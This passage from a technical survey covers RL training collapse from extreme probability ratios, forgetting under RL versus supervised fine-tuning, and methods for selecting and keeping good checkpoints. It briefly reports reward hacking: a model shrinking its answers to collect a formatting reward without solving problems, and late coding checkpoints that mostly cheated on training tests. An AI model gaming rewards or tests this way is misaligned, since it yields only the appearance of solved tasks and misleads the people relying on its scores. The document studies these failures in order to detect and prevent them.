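REINFORCE++, RLOO and GRPO all collapsed midway through training, although they estimate advantages differently. REINFORCE++ compares rewards across a whole batch, RLOO compares each answer with the others to the same question, and GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards among the answers to that question. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to a step all three share, which is multiplying the advantage by the ratio of new to old probability.

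PPO-style clipping does not cap this ratio when the advantage is negative. For an advantage of −1, a ratio of 10 and the usual limit of 1.2, the objective is

min(10 × −1, 1.2 × −1) = −10

The gradient of the ratio equals the ratio times the gradient of the log-probability, so a token with a ratio of 10 has ten times as much influence as it would at a ratio of 1. A few bad tokens whose probability has risen sharply can therefore dominate an update.

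| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE++, RLOO, GRPO | Collapsed |
| GRPO without clipping | Collapsed |
| GRPO with ratios also capped at 3 for negative advantages | Stable |
| GRPO with a KL penalty between successive policies | Stable |
| Plain policy gradient, with or without that KL penalty | Stable, but answers became trivial |
| Clipped policy gradient without the ratio, with or without that KL penalty | Stable |

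Removing the ratio, capping it or penalising large policy changes each prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that extreme ratios caused it. However, a token whose ratio exceeds the cap has no gradient, so training can't correct that token directly.

The plain policy gradient's stable curve was misleading, because the model's answers shrank until some contained little more than the marker that opens the reasoning section. The model had learned to earn the formatting reward without solving the problem. Clipping prevented this, although it affected only about 1% of tokens. The experiment used one model and one dataset, so the algorithms could rank differently on other tasks.

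### Does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on fixed answers, often written by another model, while on-policy reinforcement learning trains it on answers it generates itself. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the two by teaching models one task and testing them on others, including two safety tests. The supervised models learned from correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative loss means the average score on the other tasks rose.

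| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
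| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO gained more than supervised training in three of the six cases, so learning less doesn't fully explain why it retained skills. Removing its penalty for diverging from the original model made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's group comparison, also forgot little but usually learned less.

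Chen and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends most on where the training answers come from. Supervised training still caused severe forgetting when the original model wrote the answers, but little or none when the current model wrote new ones at the start of each pass through the data.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reached the same conclusion with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model and a robot policy. On science questions, they compared methods that differed in whether they used on-policy data and whether they trained on wrong answers. A simple on-policy method that trained only on correct answers behaved like GRPO, while an offline method that used both right and wrong answers behaved like supervised training.

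### Does KL divergence explain the difference?

Many policies can solve the same task, and Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training favours those close to the original model. In one of their experiments, a small network was shown a handwritten digit and could answer with any digit that matched it in being even or odd. Suppose the handwritten digit is even, and the network initially answers 4 with probability 0.5, 8 with probability 0.1 and an odd digit with probability 0.4.

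Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the others gives probabilities of 0.83 for 4 and 0.17 for 8. The KL divergence of this new policy π from the original π₀ is log(1/0.6), or 0.51. Supervised training on labels that are always 8 leads to a policy that is equally correct but has a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.3. The researchers prove that, in a simplified setting, policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀).

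The digit experiment measured how much each network forgot about classifying clothes, which it had learned earlier. The divergence in the other direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π), measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight changes accounted for at most 58%. In language models, KL(π₀ ‖ π) accounted for 71%.

Another test suggests that the choice of policy affects how much a network forgets. The researchers constructed supervised labels that gave perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence from the original network. Training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so a supervised method can retain old skills if its labels keep the network close to the original.

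Evidence from other language models is weaker. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, and higher divergence sometimes came with less forgetting. When a one-billion-parameter Llama model learned general knowledge, training on its own original answers gave a divergence of 39 and a loss of 34.6 points on other tasks. Training on a larger model's answers gave a higher divergence, 48, but a smaller loss, 28.9 points.

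*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compares models using a different measure of output drift. Supervised training produced almost the same drift as distillation on the model's own outputs, but the supervised model retained 83% of its earlier performance and the distilled model 95%. The experiment was small, but its results suggest that drift does not fully determine what a model loses.

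Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that a model with a larger KL divergence retained more skill than a comparison model. It had gone through supervised training and then reinforcement learning, while the comparison model had gone through only supervised training. It preserved 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between words) that the original model had used for the task, against 52% in the comparison model. This result does not directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues' claim, which concerns divergence on the new task, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks.

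In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, even on-policy reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the policy already did. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a related explanation, in which reinforcement learning strengthens every successful strategy the model already has, while supervised training strengthens only those in the demonstrations. But demonstrations can suit a model well, and one supervised Qwen model outperformed the reinforcement-learning models on science questions outside its training.

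### How much of the gap is tuning?

Supervised training's poor record comes partly from choosing settings by the new task's score alone. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated Chen and colleagues' worst case for supervised training, in which Llama 8B learned general knowledge. With different settings, supervised training matched GRPO's score on the new task and lost essentially nothing on other tasks. On a tool-use task with Qwen 7B, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the new-task score by 1 percentage point but preserved 9 points of average performance on older tasks.

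Chen and colleagues also tried a lower learning rate when training on the model's own original answers. This reduced forgetting, but the model scored lower on the new task than it did at the higher rate. Shenfeld and colleagues compared each method's best trade-offs across dozens of settings and still found an advantage for reinforcement learning. Tuning therefore explains some of the published gap, but may not explain all of it.

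Joshi and colleagues' main comparison was between supervised training and a different on-policy method, self-distillation. In self-distillation, the model writes an answer, and a copy that can see a correct demonstration supplies the target probabilities for each word. After tuning for both learning and retention, supervised training was competitive with self-distillation on science and tool use. On bar-exam questions, supervised training gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4, so on-policy data still helped there. Self-distillation was also less sensitive to the learning rate.

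### What the design choices do

Algorithms combine several design choices, and a choice that prevents one kind of loss can cause another.

| Design choice | Loss it can prevent | Loss it can cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of old data | Skills fade in states the policy no longer visits | Old data mislead the current policy, especially about actions it rarely tries | Moderate: proof and small tests by Laroche and Tachet des Combes, plus direct tests of retention on games and robot tasks |
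| Limits on policy change | A few extreme samples ruin the policy | Rare but useful actions gain probability too slowly | Moderate: controlled comparison in *CPGD*, but on one model; ordinary clipping often fails |
| Bootstrapping | Noisy returns cause poor updates | Errors in value estimates feed on themselves | Strong for the danger in small examples; weaker for deep networks, which also fail without bootstrapping |
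| Entropy bonus | The policy settles too early on a few actions | Excess randomness disrupts precise behaviour | Weak: SAC was steadier than TD3, but they differ in other ways |
| Population search | Small parameter changes break the policy | Selection drifts where the reward is silent; finely tuned skills are hard to learn | Moderate in simple control tasks for ES; unfavourable in small language models |
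| Pull towards a reference policy | Training erases earlier skills | The policy keeps old faults or stops improving | Mixed: large benefit on NetHack, little effect on GRPO's forgetting in most of Chen and colleagues' tests |

### Why the rankings may not carry over

Researchers usually tune an algorithm for its final score, which can favour hyperparameter values that make it learn quickly but forget more. Chan and colleagues did this for the simulated robots, so their rankings compare the algorithms only at those tuned values. Nisioti and colleagues show the same trade-off within PPO. In seven of nine settings, changing the number of gradient steps made learning and forgetting rise or fall together, so the amount retained barely changed.

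Differences in implementation may also change how algorithms rank. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* found GRPO slightly better than ES on an arithmetic task where earlier work had found ES far ahead, and suggests that differences in the GRPO code, settings or tests could explain this. The environment can change a ranking too. SAC's final results varied slightly more between seeds than some competitors' on HalfCheetah, but SAC was at least as consistent on most of the other robots.

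Almost none of these comparisons track anything except return across checkpoints. The language-model studies include tests of refusal, but they mostly average the results with those for other skills and compare the start of training with the end. A model could stop refusing and then start again in between without changing the result.

The wheeled-robot study by Amir and colleagues is an exception. In that study, PPO had far fewer recorded losses of protection against endless circling than DDQN or REINFORCE, although it was the only algorithm to collapse after the spike in the learning-rate test.

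## Can the best checkpoint be found and kept?

A saved checkpoint doesn't change, so a good policy can be kept once someone recognises it. When returns swing widely during training, as they do for many simulated robots, separate tests along the way usually find a better policy than the final one. In language models, the measured gains over the final policy are often close to zero. Tests of the return also don't help find a behaviour that the return doesn't measure.

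### Three rules for choosing a policy

Echevarrieta and colleagues found three rules that software libraries use to decide which policy a run returns. The *last* rule returns the final policy. The *train* rule returns the policy with the highest average return over recent training episodes. The *validation* rule periodically tests policies in separate episodes and returns the one with the best score.

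They compared the rules on their PPO runs for seven control tasks. The train rule averaged the latest 50 training episodes. The validation rule used five episodes per policy, always from the same start states, and skipped a test if it would push the total resources used for testing above about 20% of those used for learning. The table shows how often one rule's choice had a higher return than another's, leaving out ties. It groups the cases by degradation, the score from 0 to 1 for how far the current policy has fallen from the run's best.

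| Degradation | Validation beats last | Validation beats train | Train beats last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 66% | 75% | 44% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 95% | 88% | 61% |
| 0.75 or more | 100% | 92% | 80% |

The 100% is less impressive than it looks because degradation is high only when the last policy is poor, and almost any other choice would beat a poor last policy. This problem affects the comparison with the train rule less.

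A win can also be small, so the researchers measured how much of the gap between the run's worst and best policies each choice recovered. If the delivery robot's policies range from 0 to 36, choosing one that earns 30 recovers 83%. They divided each task's runs into three phases, which gives 21 cases. The median choice recovered at least 75% in all 21 cases under validation, and in 20 under each of the other rules. The last policy is usually decent, but choosing it often wastes training. In 15 of the 21 cases, the median run had reached an equally good policy within the first three-quarters of its training so far, compared with only two cases under validation.

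With a fixed budget, running more episodes per policy means testing fewer policies and can mean missing good ones. Five episodes per policy worked best of the numbers tried, although on some tasks that is too few to rank policies reliably.

For language models, choosing a checkpoint by validation reward is less clearly better than keeping the last one. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, trained three models of up to a billion parameters with GRPO and saved ten checkpoints per run. For the runs on school mathematics, they tested each model on four harder benchmarks. The checkpoint with the best validation reward beat the last one in six of the 12 comparisons and lost in the other six. The validation questions resembled the training questions, so they may have been a poor guide to performance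 on the benchmarks.

Nguyen and colleagues propose ranking checkpoints by their recent training reward on the questions that the model answered with the least certainty. This needs no extra tests, and the checkpoint it selected beat the last one in eight of the 12 comparisons. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between the three seeds.

### Keeping the best policy while training continues

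Fujimoto and colleagues built checkpoint selection into TD7, an extension of TD3. TD3 normally updates its policy after every time step, so no single policy acts for a whole episode. TD7 works in cycles instead:

1. It freezes the current policy and runs it for up to 20 episodes, which also supply training data.
2. It keeps track of the policy's lowest return. If this drops below the lowest return of the saved checkpoint, the assessment stops early.
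3. If the policy gets through all its episodes with a higher minimum, it replaces the checkpoint.
4. TD7 then makes as many updates as there were time steps in the assessment, and starts again.

When training ends, TD7 uses the checkpoint and not the current policy.

Judging by the minimum penalises policies that occasionally crash. Suppose one version of the delivery robot always earns 30, and a second earns 36 in 95% of episodes but crashes and earns nothing in the other 5%. The second has the higher average, 34.2, but a 64% chance of crashing at least once in 20 episodes.

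Long assessments slow early learning because the frozen policy keeps collecting similar data. In a test that allowed 50 episodes per assessment from the start, TD7's return on HalfCheetah after 300,000 steps was 6,658, compared with 15,031 for the standard version. TD7 therefore assesses each policy on a single episode for the first 750,000 steps. When it switches to 20 episodes, it multiplies the checkpoint's score by 0.9, since a score from one episode may have been lucky.

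The table gives average returns over ten seeds after 5 million steps.

| Task | With checkpoints | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 7,397 | 6,519 |
| Humanoid | 10,281 | 9,521 |
| Hopper | 4,075 | 3,851 |
| HalfCheetah | 18,165 | 18,328 |
| Ant | 10,133 | 10,388 |

The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap only on Walker2d. Even there, checkpoint selection may not explain the whole gain, because the version without checkpoints also differed in updating its policy after every step. In another experiment, Fujimoto and colleagues kept the training identical and changed only which policy they tested. After a million steps, the checkpoint scored higher than the current policy on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, about the same on HalfCheetah and lower on Ant, but the intervals overlapped on every task. Adding checkpoints to ordinary TD3 raised the average return on two tasks and lowered it on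 three.

### Going back to an earlier policy

TD7 continues training from the current policy, however bad it is. Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues (2019), in *Ctrl-Z*, describe a method that restores an earlier policy and resumes training from there. It trains for 30 episodes, freezes the policy and runs it for 20 more. It then compares these 20 returns with the 20 stored for each earlier checkpoint by calculating

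ρ = (pairs in which the current policy's return is higher) / 20²

Each pair matches one episode from the current policy with one from the earlier policy. If the two policies are equally good, ρ is about 0.5. If ρ is below 0.1 for any checkpoint, the method restores the checkpoint with the lowest ρ.

For a smaller example, suppose the current policy earned returns of 20, 24 and 31 in three episodes, and an earlier one earned 30, 34 and 36. The current policy has the higher return in one of the nine pairs (31 against 30), so ρ is 0.11 and training continues. If its best return had been 29, ρ would be zero and the method would revert to the earlier policy.

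This statistic comes from the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of the returns, so one extreme episode has little influence. If returns follow a normal distribution, ρ falls to 0.1 only when the current policy's average is about 1.8 standard deviations below the earlier one's, so the method misses moderate declines. The published formula also counts ties against the current policy. If two versions of the robot earn exactly 36 in every episode, ρ is zero and the method goes back to the earlier policy even though the two perform equally. Counting each tie as half a win would prevent this.

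Dasagi and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robots after randomly changing the algorithms' settings by up to 50%. The method improved DDPG on five of the robots and made no clear difference to TD3, which was already more stable.

Restoring an earlier checkpoint doesn't remove whatever caused the policy to lose the behaviour, and Dasagi and colleagues leave finding that cause to future work. If an unlucky batch of data made the policy crash, a second attempt will probably go better, but the restored policy is as fragile as before. If each update carries a 3% risk of a crash, the policy has about a 5% chance of getting through the next 100 updates without one. If the reward favours abandoning the behaviour, further training will push the policy to lose it again. If damage has built up slowly in the network, as in long PPO runs, a checkpoint from shortly before the collapse may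 already contain most of that damage.

### Combining several checkpoints

*Weight averaging* combines the parameters from many updates into one policy. After each update, it changes the average θ̄ to

θ̄ ← (1 − α)θ̄ + αθ

where θ is the latest set of parameters and α is a small number. Suppose a parameter should be 1, the policy fails if it is more than 0.1 away, and training keeps moving it between 0.8 and 1.2. Every individual policy fails. With α = 0.1, the average settles within about 0.01 of the correct value.

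Block and colleagues found that averaging reduced the swings in return in every behaviour-cloning setup they tried and never lowered performance. It also worked without reducing the learning rate, which would have slowed training. Averaging may also help in reinforcement learning, since Rahn and colleagues found that blends of two policies from the same run rarely collapsed. But it can fail when a run alternates between different strategies, as it did for neural networks in Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained task. The averaged policy is also a new policy, so it needs its own tests.

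For language models, Li and colleagues use *temporal sampling*, which draws answers from several checkpoints in turn. With eight checkpoints and 64 answers, each checkpoint generates eight. Suppose the final checkpoint never solves a certain problem, but an earlier one solves it in 30% of attempts. Sixty-four answers from the final checkpoint would all be wrong, while eight from the earlier one would have a 94% chance of including a correct answer.

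The table shows the percentage-point gains for Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of competition problems, compared with drawing all 64 answers from the final checkpoint.

| How the answers are used | AIME 2024 | AMC | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 64 is correct | 19 | 13 | 4 |
| The most common answer is correct | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| The answer a reward model rates highest is correct | 7 | 8 | 1 |

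The gains of 4 to 19 points in the top row are useful only when the answers can be checked. Majority voting, which doesn't require checking, still improved by 7 or 8 points.

Temporal sampling suits problems where one good answer is enough. It is a poor way to preserve safe behaviour, because if one of the eight checkpoints has stopped refusing harmful requests, that checkpoint answers an eighth of those requests.

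### Why the best score is too high

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score favours lucky ones when the scores are noisy. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true success rate of 80% and are each tested on 20 separate episodes. The best of the ten scores will be about 93% on average, and there is a 90% chance that at least one checkpoint scores 90% or more. The chosen checkpoint will still succeed only 80% of the time. Even with 200 episodes each, the best score averages about 84%.

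Testing the chosen policy on episodes that weren't used to choose it removes this bias. If the owner runs it for another 200 episodes and requires at least 180 successes, a policy with a true success rate of 80% has less than a 0.1% chance of passing.

TD7 lowers its checkpoint's score once but doesn't retest the checkpoint. An ordinary policy whose minimum return was high by luck can therefore remain the checkpoint for a long time, even when training produces better policies.

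In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured how much choosing a checkpoint improves results on new questions. The best and worst checkpoints in their main set of runs typically differed by 3.5 percentage points. But in 60 runs on mathematics, choosing the checkpoint that was most accurate on about 300 validation questions gained 0.01 points over keeping the last one, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Choosing by validation loss, the error in predicting the words of the reference answers, was 0.70 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint.

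Noise helps explain the small gain. For a model with 70% accuracy, a score on 300 questions has a standard error of about 2.6 points, close to the whole spread between checkpoints, though using the same questions for every checkpoint cancels some of this noise. Chang and colleagues studied supervised training, but the same reasoning applies to any run whose checkpoints differ only slightly. By contrast, a simulated walker can lose more than half its return in one update, and a few episodes are enough to detect a drop that large.

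### Behaviour that the return does not measure

Choosing a checkpoint by its return does not protect a property that the reward does not measure. If the two routes are equally long and half of the robot's highest-return checkpoints cross the carpet, choosing among them by return has an even chance of picking one that does. For example, Amir and colleagues' wheeled robots could lose their protection against endless circling while still almost always reaching their targets.

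Selecting checkpoints by reward makes things worse when breaking the property earns more reward. If crossing the carpet is a shortcut, the validation rule will select a policy that crosses it. In Beigi and colleagues' programming runs, selecting checkpoints by their scores on the training tests would have favoured late checkpoints that mostly cheated.

### Choosing on return and a property together

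The owner of the delivery robot can choose a checkpoint that earns a high return and also touches the carpet in under 1% of deliveries:

1. Before training, decide on the lowest acceptable return and the limit on carpet touches. Set aside one group of start states for choosing and another for the final check.
2. Save the policy at regular intervals, along with everything needed to resume training. Run every checkpoint from the same start states and record both its return and its carpet touches.
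3. Reject the checkpoints that clearly break the carpet limit, then rank the rest by return. If several are about equal, prefer one whose neighbours in the run also did well, since a lucky score is less likely there.
4. Test the top candidate on the reserved start states. If it makes 299 deliveries without a touch, the owner can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 1%. This test is hard to pass, and a policy with a true rate of 0.5% would do so only 22% of the time. With 2,000 deliveries and up to 12 touches allowed, that policy would pass about 79% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% only about 4%.
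5. If the candidate fails, test the next one on new episodes. Each extra candidate is another chance to pass by luck, so an owner who is willing to try three should require 408 clean deliveries from each. If none passes, change the reward or the training method and start a new run.
6. Use the saved copy without further training. If training resumes, test the new policy for both return and carpet touches before it replaces the old one.
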